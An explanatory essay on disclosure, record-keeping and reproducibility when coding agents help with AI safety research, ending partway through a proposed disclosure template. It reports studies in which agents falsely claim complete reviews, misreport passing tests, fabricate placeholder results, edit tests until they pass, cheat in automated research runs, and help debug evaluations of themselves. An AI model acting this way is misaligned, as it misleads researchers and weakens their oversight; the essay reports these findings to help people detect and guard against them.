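# Disclosure, responsibility and reproducibility in AI-assisted safety research

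## What AI-assisted safety research is and what its readers need to know

AI safety research studies how AI systems might cause harm, through accidents, misuse or goals their developers never intended, and how to prevent it. Much of the experimental work is on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A typical experiment has four parts: the model being tested, a set of prompts, a judge that labels the model's answers, and an analysis that turns the labels into a result. The judge is often a second language model, because few research groups can pay people to read thousands of answers.

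*The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) followed this pattern in a study of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Keough put 350 prompts to eight versions of Google's Gemini, with and without instructions to place truth above agreement, and collected 8,830 answers. A Gemini model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for sycophancy, truthfulness and refusal, and five people supplied 236 ratings to check the model's scores. Statistical tests then compared the generations of Gemini.

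Such research is AI-assisted when a language model also does part of the researchers' own work. The assistant may be a chat model, which returns text when a researcher pastes in a paragraph or an error message. Increasingly, it is a coding agent, a language model that works over many steps, reading and editing files, running programs and acting on their output. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples of coding agents.

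### Where AI enters a study

For *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), the authors wrote 100 seed questions and Claude Opus 5 paraphrased each one 11 times. Generative tools also produced and filtered the training data, and Claude Fable 5.1 helped design the test scenarios and write the training and evaluation code. A model classified the answers. The authors drafted the paper themselves and used AI only to shorten the text and correct the grammar.

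In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of how language models describe themselves, Claude Code implemented the test programs, ran and monitored experiments, helped to interpret results, proposed follow-up experiments, drafted text and audited the paper's claims. The authors designed the study and made the statistical decisions themselves. Other language models graded answers, generated scenarios and played the user as fixed parts of the experimental setup.

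A single paper can therefore involve language models as subjects, as instruments and as assistants. *Building to the Test* (2026), a study of coding agents, has separate disclosures for the agents under study, the AI help with its evaluation code and the AI help with its manuscript, on the ground that accountability differs in each. The separation also helps readers, because a model's failure has different consequences in each role. Bad behavior by the model under test is a finding, whereas wrong labels from a model used as a judge are measurement error, which the authors can estimate. A mistake in code that an assistant wrote may leave no sign in the paper.

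Some researchers now delegate nearly the whole research process to AI agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on one bad behaviour at a time. Each agent read a literature survey compiled by other agents, proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. It repeated this process for up to 48 hours. For all ten behaviours tested, including sycophancy, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The researchers also monitored 1,601 runs and excluded 2.4% of them for cheating, which included resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

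### How common it is

Nobody has a good count of AI-assisted safety research. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) comes closest for research agents, meaning software that uses language models to carry out parts of a research project. Its two registries, frozen on 10 June 2026, hold 139 public code repositories and 101 records of papers. The repositories include benchmarks, libraries and reading lists as well as agents that run, and 83 of the 139 came from two existing lists. On 26 July, Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin searched again and collected 962 repositories created since the freeze, of which 319 passed a mechanical filter. They call this search a sample, not a census, and the 319 had not gone through the same admission process as the 139, so the two figures do not give a growth rate. Neither registry covers private use, and the amount of it is unknown.

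The survey is itself AI-assisted work, and its authors disclose how much agents did. Coding agents drafted every record in both registries, the authors computed their headline counts from those drafts, and no second annotator coded the same records. A later check compared 538 of the codings with the underlying repositories and papers. It found no contradictions in the four categories that support the main design findings, but 10 of the 64 codings in the category for recurring design patterns were wrong. Agents also screened the 319 newer repositories. The authors ordered fifteen re-checks of the most consequential flags, and eleven refuted the original report, though each re-check had instructions to refute by default, which will have raised that number. The two authors retain responsibility for the whole paper, "including the parts an agent drafted first".

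Direct measures of AI use in research come mostly from outside safety research. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 social scientists in February and March 2026, in which 81% had tried chatbots in their research and 20% had adopted coding agents. Safety researchers work with language models every day and may well use agents more than social scientists do. BlueDot's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* advises newcomers to let AI write their code and asserts that the most productive safety researchers already do, but it doesn't measure how many do. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, requires authors to disclose any use of language models, and *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that 64% of the 2026 submissions included a disclosure. Because the rule covers polishing a sentence as well as building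 an experiment, the figure is little help in estimating how many used agents.

### An invented study

The following study and its numbers are invented. Two authors and one coding agent test whether a new training method reduces sycophancy. They give a model the same 1,200 prompts before and after the training, and a judge model labels each answer as sycophantic or not. It labels 408 answers (34%) as sycophantic before training and 252 (21%) after.

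The fall is 156 answers, or 13 percentage points. The sampling error on that difference is about 1.8 points if the two sets of answers are treated as independent, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. Readers have more reason to question the code that sent the prompts, the judge, whether the authors left out any runs, and whether the agent did what it reported.

The *transcript* is the saved record of an agent's session, including every instruction, tool call (a request to open a file or run a program), result and message. It matters because an agent's closing report can be false. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported reading a program's full source code after accessing 41 of its 100 files.

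An *artifact* is any file that a paper's claims are based on. The artifacts in the invented study are the prompts, the 2,400 answers, the judge's labels, the training and analysis code, and the transcripts. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) is a real study whose author had AI help with the code. Its repository holds the exact prompts, records of the runs, and a map from each reported result to the files it came from.

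A *hash* is a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. If someone alters one character in one of the 1,200 prompts, the hash of the prompt file changes. Anyone who has the file and the published hash can therefore check whether the file has been altered, but not whether its contents are correct.

*Preregistration* means writing down the hypotheses, methods and analysis before any result exists, and depositing the plan where later changes would be visible. A frozen protocol is a plan that has been fixed and hashed before there are results. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) sealed its protocols, code and inputs in commits before its main data collection. A commit is a saved state of a project, identified by a hash. A protocol for the invented study would state that all 1,200 prompts count and what happens when the judge gives no readable label.

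Outsiders can then check a result in three ways, which differ in how much of the original work they reuse.

| Check | What the checker reuses | What is new | Applied to the invented study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reanalysis | The saved model outputs | The calculation | Recount the labels on the 2,400 saved answers and see whether the totals are 408 and 252 |
| Re-execution | The authors' own code | The outputs | Run the training and the test again; any mistake in the code comes back with it |
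| Independent replication | The claim | The code or the data, and the people | Another group writes its own test of whether the training method reduces sycophancy |

Papers differ in how they use terms such as "reproduction" and "replication". *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) uses "recomputation" for running frozen scripts on released files, "reproduction" for an independent implementation, and "replication" for new runs and new data. Looking at what a checker reused is safer than relying on the term. Companies also change or withdraw the models they offer over the internet, so the same code can return different answers a year later even if nobody made a mistake. For that reason, *Strangers to Themselves* treats its saved measurements as the reference for its numbers, and its code as the reference for repeating the study on new models.

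### Why safety work raises the stakes

All of this applies to any field that uses coding agents. Safety research has three further difficulties.

The model that writes the code may be the model under study. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed such a case in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document that reports the tests behind a model's release. Under time pressure, its staff had used the model extensively through Claude Code to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it. It judged the risk in this case not significant because it thought dangerous and coherent misaligned goals were unlikely in models trained by its current methods, and it had found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6. The second reason is weaker to the extent that the evidence came from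 those same evaluations, because they relied on code the model had helped to fix.

Small research teams also use AI models to help carry out research on those same models. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models as reviewers of faulty code. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, also wrote the analysis scripts, computed every statistic and drafted the paper. For one research question, two Claude models classified the reviews with no human check. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) experimented on Claude Opus 5 while other sessions of the same model helped critique the research and review its artifacts.

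This can go wrong without any hidden intention. If the agent in the invented study treats flattery as ordinary politeness, it may write judge instructions that let flattery pass. It is hard to say how large such effects are. Keough tested eight models and used one of them as the judge, and that model came out as the least sycophantic. But the judge scored models of its own generation slightly more harshly than the others, and he concludes that his data cannot settle whether there was a bias. He also did not log which judge model scored each answer, so nobody can confirm from the released files that a single judge scored them all.

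Safety researchers often claim that a bad behaviour is absent, or rarer than before, and a broken test can give the same result as a safe model. When a test of mathematical ability breaks, scores usually drop and somebody investigates, but a broken test for deception may find no deception, which is the result everyone hoped for. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) documents this problem in tools that use language models to search software for security holes. One of them, ai-sast, treats any reply that does not begin with "TRUE" as safe. Another, iris, turns a reply that it cannot parse into an empty result. The paper recommends recording "not analyzed" separately from "clean".

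The same slip could produce the whole result of the invented study. Suppose the agent's script counts an answer as sycophantic only when the judge's reply opens with the word "sycophantic". The training makes the model's answers longer, and on 156 sycophantic answers the judge runs out of space before it gives a label. The totals would be 408 and 252, as reported, even though the training had not reduced sycophancy, and the program would finish without an error message. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that generated code can run successfully and still implement the wrong algorithm.

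An automatic judge that works as designed can also give misleading results. The one in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test of how models respond to prompts built to defeat their safeguards, labelled 16.4% of hazardous responses safe and 37.9% of safe responses hazardous. With those error rates, a model that never gave a hazardous response would still appear to fail more than a third of the time. Comparing two models with the same judge removes part of the error, but only if the judge errs equally on both, and training that changes a model's style can make the error rates differ. A well-built test may also find no problem because it was too small to detect one. Independent replication would catch many of these faults, but *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that it is uncommon in AI research, and in this field a false sense of security could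 be catastrophic.

Finally, some artifacts are too dangerous to publish. The prompts in the invented study are harmless, but a study of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with requests it should refuse, may produce a collection of working attacks, and a study of biological risk may contain answers that would help someone build a weapon. Access to the model can also be an obstacle. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms, and the form for general use has added safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. An outsider with only that form could not re-execute a study whose prompts set off the safeguards. Authors can publish hashes of the files they withhold and show the files to a few people under agreed conditions, but most readers will have to rely on the authors' account.

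So a reader of the invented paper who sees the fall from 34% to 21% needs to know what the AI did, who is responsible for the claims, and how others can check them.

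## Recording and checking what the coding agent did

When a coding agent finishes a job, it writes a short report on what it did. This report is the easiest thing to keep. The most detailed evidence against treating it as the record of the work comes from OverclaimBench, the test suite behind *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*.

### How reliable an agent's report is

The researchers gave agents five reviewing tasks. Two involved text: turning a software team's backlog into a work plan, and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. The other three involved reviewing program code. The collections ranged from 100 to 519 files, and any of the proprietary models could process a whole collection at once. Eight proprietary models ran in their makers' own tools, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Claude Code. Every model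 did every task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, for a total of 1,140 runs.

A program then worked out from each transcript which files the agent had opened. It counted a file as touched if the output of the agent's tools included at least one line found only in that file. A file name or a command alone did not count. The test is still lenient, because one line is enough even for a file with several hundred. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% had read less than half of the lines.

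Even by this measure, 67.9% of the runs were incomplete. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared each incomplete run's report with the list of untouched files and found 80.4% of the reports misleading. In 52.8% of the reports, the agent claimed a complete review, and in 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Only 19.6% disclosed it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one proof but reported reading all 240 in full.

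| Model | Runs | Touched every file | Disclosed the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 100 | 22 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 100 | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 100 | 18 | 8 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 100 | 33 | 10 | 15 | 42 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 0 | 6 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
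| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 25 | 13 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 | 82% |
| Grok-4.6 | 100 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 35 | 67% |
| GLM-5.3 | 100 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |

All of Opus 5's misleading reports contained a false claim, whereas Grok-4.6's mostly just didn't mention the gap. An omission is harder to catch because the report contains no false sentence for an author to check.

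The researchers planted one to four defects in each collection. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file. That is about 1.8 times the rate, though the ratio is rough because it pools tasks of different difficulty. Runs that disclosed an incomplete review missed even more, 76.8%, partly because many of them were proof reviews, where the defects were hard to spot. Readers of those reports could at least see that the review was incomplete.

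Many coding agents can hand parts of a job to subagents, which work separately and report back. In a further experiment with six models and 1,200 runs, the researchers required subagents in half of the runs and prohibited them in the other half. With subagents, 195 of 600 reviews were incomplete, compared with 342 of 600 without them, and the share of planted defects identified in the reports was 69.6% instead of 49.9%. Among incomplete reviews, the share with misleading reports was higher with subagents, at 93.8% compared with 80.7%, but the total number of misleading reports was lower, at about 183 compared with about 276. Requiring subagents is therefore worthwhile, but the closing report is still not a reliable record of the review.

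These rates do not carry over directly to research. All five tasks were file reviews, and the researchers designed them to demand thorough reading because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They designed the tasks mostly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. The judge model gave eight verdicts on each incomplete run, and all eight agreed in 91.1% of cases, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that people would agree with it.

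Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 everyday sessions between programmers and coding agents. They found 16,118 episodes in which the user objected or corrected the agent. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for instance by wrongly saying that a test had passed. This figure excludes false reports that users didn't notice. Between February 2025 and April 2026, such episodes became less frequent overall, but the share involving false reports grew, although the growth was not statistically significant within either of the two kinds of tool studied.

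*Into the Unknown* (2026) had nine agents each write follow-up papers to fifteen recent papers in the computational and physical sciences. In total, its judge model found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 submissions, and numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined 256 numerical claims from 18 of these submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. An author who only checks that a number appears in the results folder would miss most of these errors, since in their data that kind of search accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers.

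The number of papers that fail depends heavily on the judge. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents under test. On a sample of 30 submissions, Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra did. Their finding about misattributed numbers is more reliable because it is based on human labels.

### What to save while working

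To establish which run produced a number, the authors need a record made during the work. It should contain:

- The exact model identifier and the date, and for an open-weight model the company that served it. In OverclaimBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 61% of the planted defects when it ran through Baidu and 42% through another provider, Novita.
- The name and version of the tool. Coding tools add instructions of their own to the researcher's. A user's bug report cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* alleges that version 2.1.219 of Claude Code told Opus 5, and no other model, not to use subagents unless the user asked for them.
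- The instructions, including any standing instruction files that the agent reads at the start of each session.
- The transcripts, with those of the subagents, which some tools store separately.
- The code changes, saved as small commits. Bridgeford, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science*, advise committing before every major change, so that the researcher can go back if the agent goes astray.
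- Failed and discarded runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point to a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. The transcripts showed it.
- Human decisions, with the date and the reason. A transcript may show that a researcher told the agent to drop 40 answers, but it won't show why unless somebody wrote the reason down.

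A script can collect the first two items. In OverclaimBench, each run wrote its model identifier, tool version and date to a file. Recording the rest takes some discipline, and many projects do not do it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, found that code was released for 83% of them, but traces and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) for only 38%. Transcripts can contain passwords and private data, so authors will often publish a shorter copy than they keep.

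Commit labels can show that an AI tool contributed to a change, but they can't replace this record. Git, the program most researchers use to manage commits, lets people add labelled lines at the end of the message describing a change. "Co-authored-by" names a second author, and some coding agents add this line to name themselves. "Assisted-by" names a tool that helped without calling it an author, and some projects want the model version there too. Neither label includes the instructions given to the agent, identifies the lines it wrote, or shows that a person read them. Anyone can add or delete a label, and code pasted from a chat window has none unless somebody adds it.

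Commits also preserve only the work that people kept. In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding-agent sessions, 44% of the code agents produced ended up in users' commits. Only the transcripts can show the other 56%, which in a research project might include an analysis with an unwelcome result.

Researchers cannot reconstruct some parts of the record later. *Selecting and Composing Agent Design Patterns* (Huang, Ru and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to build reliable software agents, discloses that OpenAI's Codex helped to search the material and design the experiments, wrote test systems and audit programs, and drafted substantial portions of the text. But the researchers did not consistently keep the exact model identifiers. Codex can run different models, so if one of them later proves prone to a particular mistake, they will not know which of their programs to check again.

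An older experiment in the same paper has a similar gap. Its records name the model only as "gpt-4", an alias that does not identify a fixed version, so they are not enough to run the same model again. But the outputs had survived, and Huang and colleagues used them to recompute every reported score exactly. They also found that the ranking depended on the scoring formula. When they removed the credit for citing the right section of the source document, the leading method fell from 0.64 to 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the simplest method's 0.43.

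### Faults to look for

A complete record shows what the agent did, but the authors still have to find out whether the work was correct. Some faults are common enough to check for specifically.

Coding agents sometimes insert placeholder data, which are invented numbers used to get a program running or to stand in for an experiment that failed. In *MLR-Bench* (2025), Claude Code reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data in eight of ten research tasks, and the behaviour persisted when the instructions forbade fabrication. *EXP-Bench* (2025) documents an agent that created results files with the scores typed directly into the code. *PRBench* (2026), which tests agents on physics papers, describes agents that write a plausible simulation, run into errors, and then fill the output files with fixed values or fitted curves. These files have the right format, so a glance at the results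 folder does not reveal the fabrication.

Newer agents may do this less. Alfaqeeh and colleagues reviewed the verdicts on the 135 submissions and found that submissions almost never failed the criteria for typed-in values and leaked test data. Those verdicts came from a single judge model, though, and a model can overlook fabrication. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a judge model giving full marks to a report in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro claimed to have catalogued 30 passages in one historical text and 14 in another as a robustness check. The code contained no such catalogue, only 21 features that the agent had scored itself.

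Coding agents can also hide failures that the researcher needs to see, because they tend to make programs robust by having them retry after an error or carry on without the missing item. Huang and colleagues measured this effect in a simulated service that publishes maps. Without safeguards, the program falsely reported success in 8 of 12 test scenarios. When they added retries but no inspection of the finished map, the number rose to 10, because the program got past the first, visible error and then delivered a broken map.

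Test data can also leak into training. If some of the 1,200 prompts in the invented study were among the training examples, the model could have learned the right answers to those prompts without becoming less sycophantic in general. In the blog post *The Engineering Foundations in Empirical AI Safety*, Liu calls this a common failure and recommends hashing the exact dataset used. A program can compare the two sets of prompts in seconds and find copies, but it will miss paraphrases, so somebody should also look at the closest matches.

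Liu describes two more faults relevant to safety research. A results file with "final" in its name may predate an important correction to the code. In an experiment on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its scoring, a broken reward that always equals zero can make the model look well behaved because it has nothing to exploit.

### Checks and what each one catches

Reading the code changes is the most direct check, and it catches hard-coded results, dropped data and altered tests. Bridgeford and colleagues warn that models often modify a test until it passes instead of fixing the program, so a change to a test file deserves at least as much attention as a change to the analysis. In the invented study, a careful reader would question the line that counts every reply not beginning with "sycophantic" as a good answer.

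How well reading the code works as a check depends on how well the reader understands it. Edmunds points out in *Responsible use of AI in research software* that researchers who know their own discipline well may not know enough programming to tell what generated code does. Another model can read the code instead, but it may also miss errors. In OverclaimBench, some agents received a file with a defective proof and certified it. In their reports, they restated the faulty step in its correct form, apparently describing the proof they expected rather than the one in the file. A model reviewing familiar analysis code could make the same mistake.

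Even a researcher who isn't skilled at reading code can test a program by running it on a few inputs whose correct outputs are known. For the invented study, these could be twenty handwritten judge replies, including an empty one, one that breaks off early, and one that opens with "The answer is sycophantic". The faulty script would get all three wrong if the answers being judged were sycophantic. Liu mentions a real scoring script that accepted "$5" but rejected "5 dollars", an error that a single such test would have exposed. A person should write the expected outputs, and the agent should not have permission to edit them.

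Researchers can test a check by planting errors and seeing whether it catches them. OverclaimBench's designers confirmed beforehand that a model would report each defect when shown only the relevant files, and would not report it after they had repaired it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues did something similar with numbers. Their program traces each number in a paper to a result file by comparing the words around the number with the labels in the file. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered versions of the number, and certifies the original only if it has a better match than every altered version. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications. They also judged more than half of the uncertified numbers to be traceable, so a failure to certify a number is a reason to check it but not evidence of an error. In the invented study, the researchers could add 20 plainly flattering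 answers to the judge's queue and count how many it labels as sycophantic.

A second implementation catches mistakes that one programmer makes and another does not. Huang and colleagues used a separate audit program, which shared no scoring code with the first, to work out the outcome of each of 2,160 runs from the saved files. The two programs agreed on every run. But both came from the same AI-assisted workflow, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, so they may share an agent's misunderstanding of the task. The second implementation is more useful if a person or a different model writes it from the study's written plan without seeing the first.

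### What a hand-check of 60 labels can show

The remaining check is to go through a random sample of the data by hand, which can catch faults that nobody thought to test for. Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to extract episodes from their coding sessions, and noticed two recurring mistakes when they read 100 of its records. One was flagging agent behaviour that the programmer had not objected to. They added a second stage of filtering, which removed 46% of the records. Two people then read a random 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% of them genuine (95% interval 89% to 96%). That sample could not reveal what the extraction had missed, so they also rated 30 whole sessions for completeness.

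In the invented study, the authors randomly select 60 of the 1,200 post-training labels. They read the corresponding answers without seeing the judge's labels, decide for themselves which are sycophantic, and find that the judge labeled all 60 correctly.

If a share *p* of all the labels is wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones is (1 − *p*)^60. This chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, which is therefore the 95% upper bound on the error rate and corresponds to about 58 labels. If all 58 were sycophantic answers that the judge had labelled harmless, and the labels from before the training were correct, the fall would shrink from 13 percentage points to about 8. The main finding would still hold, but the size of the fall would be much less certain than the sampling error suggests.

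A sample of 60 can easily miss smaller faults. Suppose the script mislabels 36 sycophantic answers, or 3% of all answers. The chance that none of them is in the sample is 0.97^60, or about 16%. The paper would then report 252 sycophantic answers when the true number was 288, and a fall of 13 points when the true fall was 10. By contrast, the 156 judge replies that broke off early affected 13% of the labels, and only about one sample of 60 in 4,000 would miss them all.

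A larger sample helps but takes more work. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one error, the authors need to check 99 labels if 3% are wrong and 299 if 1% are. Checking where errors are likely often takes less work. If the authors suspect that the judge overlooks flattery, they can draw all 60 labels from the 948 answers labelled as not sycophantic, and the chance of missing all 36 errors falls to about 10%. If they suspect the script, they can have it list every judge reply that contains no readable label, which would reveal every fault of that kind.

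The calculation assumes that the two authors' judgements are correct, but the authors have an interest in the result, so they should label separately and record where they differ. The sample also has to be random, because 60 answers from the top of the file might all come from the same kind of prompt. It covers only the labels from after the training. An error in the other 1,200 labels would change the result just as much, so those need their own sample.

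## Deciding what to disclose and writing the statement

Transcripts and hand-checks help a reader only if the paper mentions them. Authors usually do this in an AI-use statement, where they say what they used AI for and how they checked its work. Conferences and publishers have such different rules about these statements that one conference may require authors to describe their use of a coding agent in full, while another may not require them to mention the same use at all.

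### What the rules ask about a coding agent

For its 2026 conference, ICLR told authors to disclose any use of a language model in the paper and in the submission form. The organisers' examples include writing experiment code and analysing results, so the rule covers any use of a coding agent. They based the rule on the conference's code of ethics, which requires authors to acknowledge all contributions to the research.

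The rule for 2027 is more detailed. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires a disclosure section and sorts research tasks into two lists. Authors must disclose AI help with tasks on the first list, which include generating synthetic data, proposing hypotheses, designing experiments or giving feedback on them, implementing methods, cleaning data and interpreting results. Disclosure is only recommended for tasks on the second list, which include creating or editing software code, suggesting experimental parameters, making figures and drafting text.

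NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, asks for much less. In 2025, it asked authors to describe a language model used in implementing their method only if the model was "an important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". Authors did not have to mention grammar checkers or "programming aid for editing purposes". In 2026, NeurIPS kept this test, explicitly extended it to agents, and changed the exemption to "basic code assistance", which it does not define. An agent that writes a whole evaluation has surely given more than basic assistance. But so many researchers now use coding agents that authors could argue that this use is standard and leave the agent out.

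ICML, the third of the large machine-learning conferences, has a detailed policy on language models for 2026, but it covers only reviewing. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) lists ICML among the conferences with no disclosure rule for authors.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a learned society whose policy many other conferences follow. In 2025, ACM required authors to disclose content they had generated with AI, including code and data, and advised them to disclose when in doubt. Spelling, grammar and translation tools were exempt. In older guidance in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, ACM asked authors to disclose in proportion to how much content they had generated. The amount of generated code is a poor guide to what to disclose, because a single wrong line in the script that reads the judge's labels could produce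 the whole result of the invented study. ACM revised its policy in 2026 and still requires authors to disclose AI used in the research itself, including coding and analysis.

| Rule | When authors must disclose | What this means for the agent in the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Any use | Disclose |
| ICLR 2027 | Any use for a task on the required list | Disclose if the agent implemented methods or did another required task; otherwise recommended |
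| NeurIPS 2025 | Use that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | Unclear; editing help with code is exempt |
| NeurIPS 2026 | The same, with agents named | Unclear; "basic code assistance" is exempt |
| ICML 2026 | No rule for authors | Nothing required |
| ACM | Generated content, including code | Disclose |

### Resolving the ambiguity in the ICLR 2027 list

A coding agent that writes a training program both implements a method and creates software code. ICLR's 2027 policy requires disclosure for "implement methods" but only recommends it for "create or edit software code", and it doesn't define either phrase.

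Many of the task names in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey also appear in ICLR's lists, but the survey's name for its coding task is longer and covers only code for data analysis, statistics or simulations. ICLR may mean the same thing by its shorter phrase. In that case, authors have to disclose AI help with code that carries out the paper's method, but not with code that analyses the results. For the invented study, they would have to disclose that an agent wrote the training program, but could omit its help with the script that reads the judge's labels. That would be bad, because a fault in either program could create the reported effect.

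Authors can avoid the problem by asking what the agent decided while writing the code. In the faulty version of the invented study, the agent counted every judge reply that did not open with "sycophantic" as a good answer. That was a decision about how to measure sycophancy, and help with research methodology is on the required list. The list also includes cleaning data and interpreting results, which agents often do during a programming job without being asked separately. Authors who check their transcripts against the list will usually find at least one required task.

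If they are still unsure, they should treat the code as a required item, because an unnecessary disclosure adds only a sentence, while omitting a required one breaks the rule. Code that cannot affect any number or claim in the paper, such as a script that sets the fonts in a chart, can safely go on the recommended list.

### What readers want and what authors write

Mohapatra and Pruthi examined the policies of 65 leading computer science conferences in January 2026 and reviewed them again in May. They found disclosure rules at 35. Of these, 29 borrow closely from the policy of a learned society, and 21 link to, mention or quote ACM's policy. The four societies they studied (AAAI, ACL, ACM and IEEE) had each revised their policies between one and four times since early 2023, mostly in minor ways, and none told authors which details to give.

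Mohapatra and Pruthi then surveyed 109 computer science researchers, who rated how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks, from 1 (no need) to 5 (always needed). They rated each task under three conditions: the question did not mention how much the human did, the author did most of the work and checked the AI's output closely, or the AI did most of the work and the author checked it loosely.

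The average rating was 2.95, close to "sometimes needed", but opinions varied widely. Synthetic data received the highest rating, 4.02, while new hypotheses received 3.54 and writing or editing code received 2.96. Low human involvement raised ratings by an average of 0.49 points, and high involvement lowered them by 0.44. If the average increase for low involvement applies to code, code that an agent wrote under loose supervision would be rated about 3.4 or 3.5. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose mandatory disclosure from 3.5 upwards, so this kind of coding is on the border, although they recommend but would not require disclosure for coding in general.

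Of the respondents, 71% wanted a statement to include a declaration of responsibility, and 62% wanted an account of human oversight. Fewer than half wanted it to name the model. The least popular item was a list of tasks for which the authors had *not* used AI.

These are mostly the views of young academics. The average age was under 27, 70 of the 109 respondents had at most three years of research experience, and only three worked in industry. People who volunteer for a survey about disclosure probably care about it more than their colleagues.

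Mohapatra and Pruthi used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for disclosure statements in 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 3,216 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. It found 13,867 statements, in 64% of the ICLR papers and 40% of the EMNLP papers. Gemini also labelled the contents of the statements. Its labels scored 96.5% for the details and 90.6% for the tasks when compared with three researchers' labels on a sample of 100 statements.

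| Task | Need for disclosure (1 to 5) | Share of ICLR statements | Share of EMNLP statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing a paper for readability | below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclose the uses of AI that readers care about least. Part of this mismatch is innocent, as Mohapatra and Pruthi mention, because people use AI to polish text far more often than to generate data. Their search method adds to the mismatch. They instructed Gemini to look in the ICLR papers for a dedicated passage on how the authors had prepared the manuscript and to skip remarks in the methods section, so a paper that described its synthetic data only in its methods would count as not having disclosed it.

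Even so, the figures imply that only about one in ten papers at each conference, counting those without a statement, disclosed AI help with code in this way. Actual use was probably higher, but the study did not measure it.

The gap on responsibility is harder to explain away. Although 71% of the respondents wanted a declaration of responsibility, only 23% of the ICLR statements and 2% of the EMNLP statements contain one. At EMNLP, authors could disclose their AI use in a submission checklist, and 91% of the statements were only one or two sentences long, which left little room for the declaration. Both conferences hold authors responsible even without it, but its absence suggests that most authors wrote the statement to comply with a rule and gave little thought to its readers.

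Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authorship did not explain the repetition. According to the statement, a language model had polished the writing but played no part in the ideas, methods or experimental design, and the authors took full responsibility. The statement included every detail that readers expect and may have been true of some of the papers, but nobody can tell which ones.

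### The proposed template

To bring practice closer to expectations, Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a template. It sorts the 21 tasks by their ratings into three mandatory ones (generating synthetic data, developing theoretical models and proposing hypotheses), 13 recommended ones and five optional ones. In the statement, authors give:

- the mandatory tasks for which they used AI
- the mandatory tasks for which they did not use it, and those that do not apply to the paper
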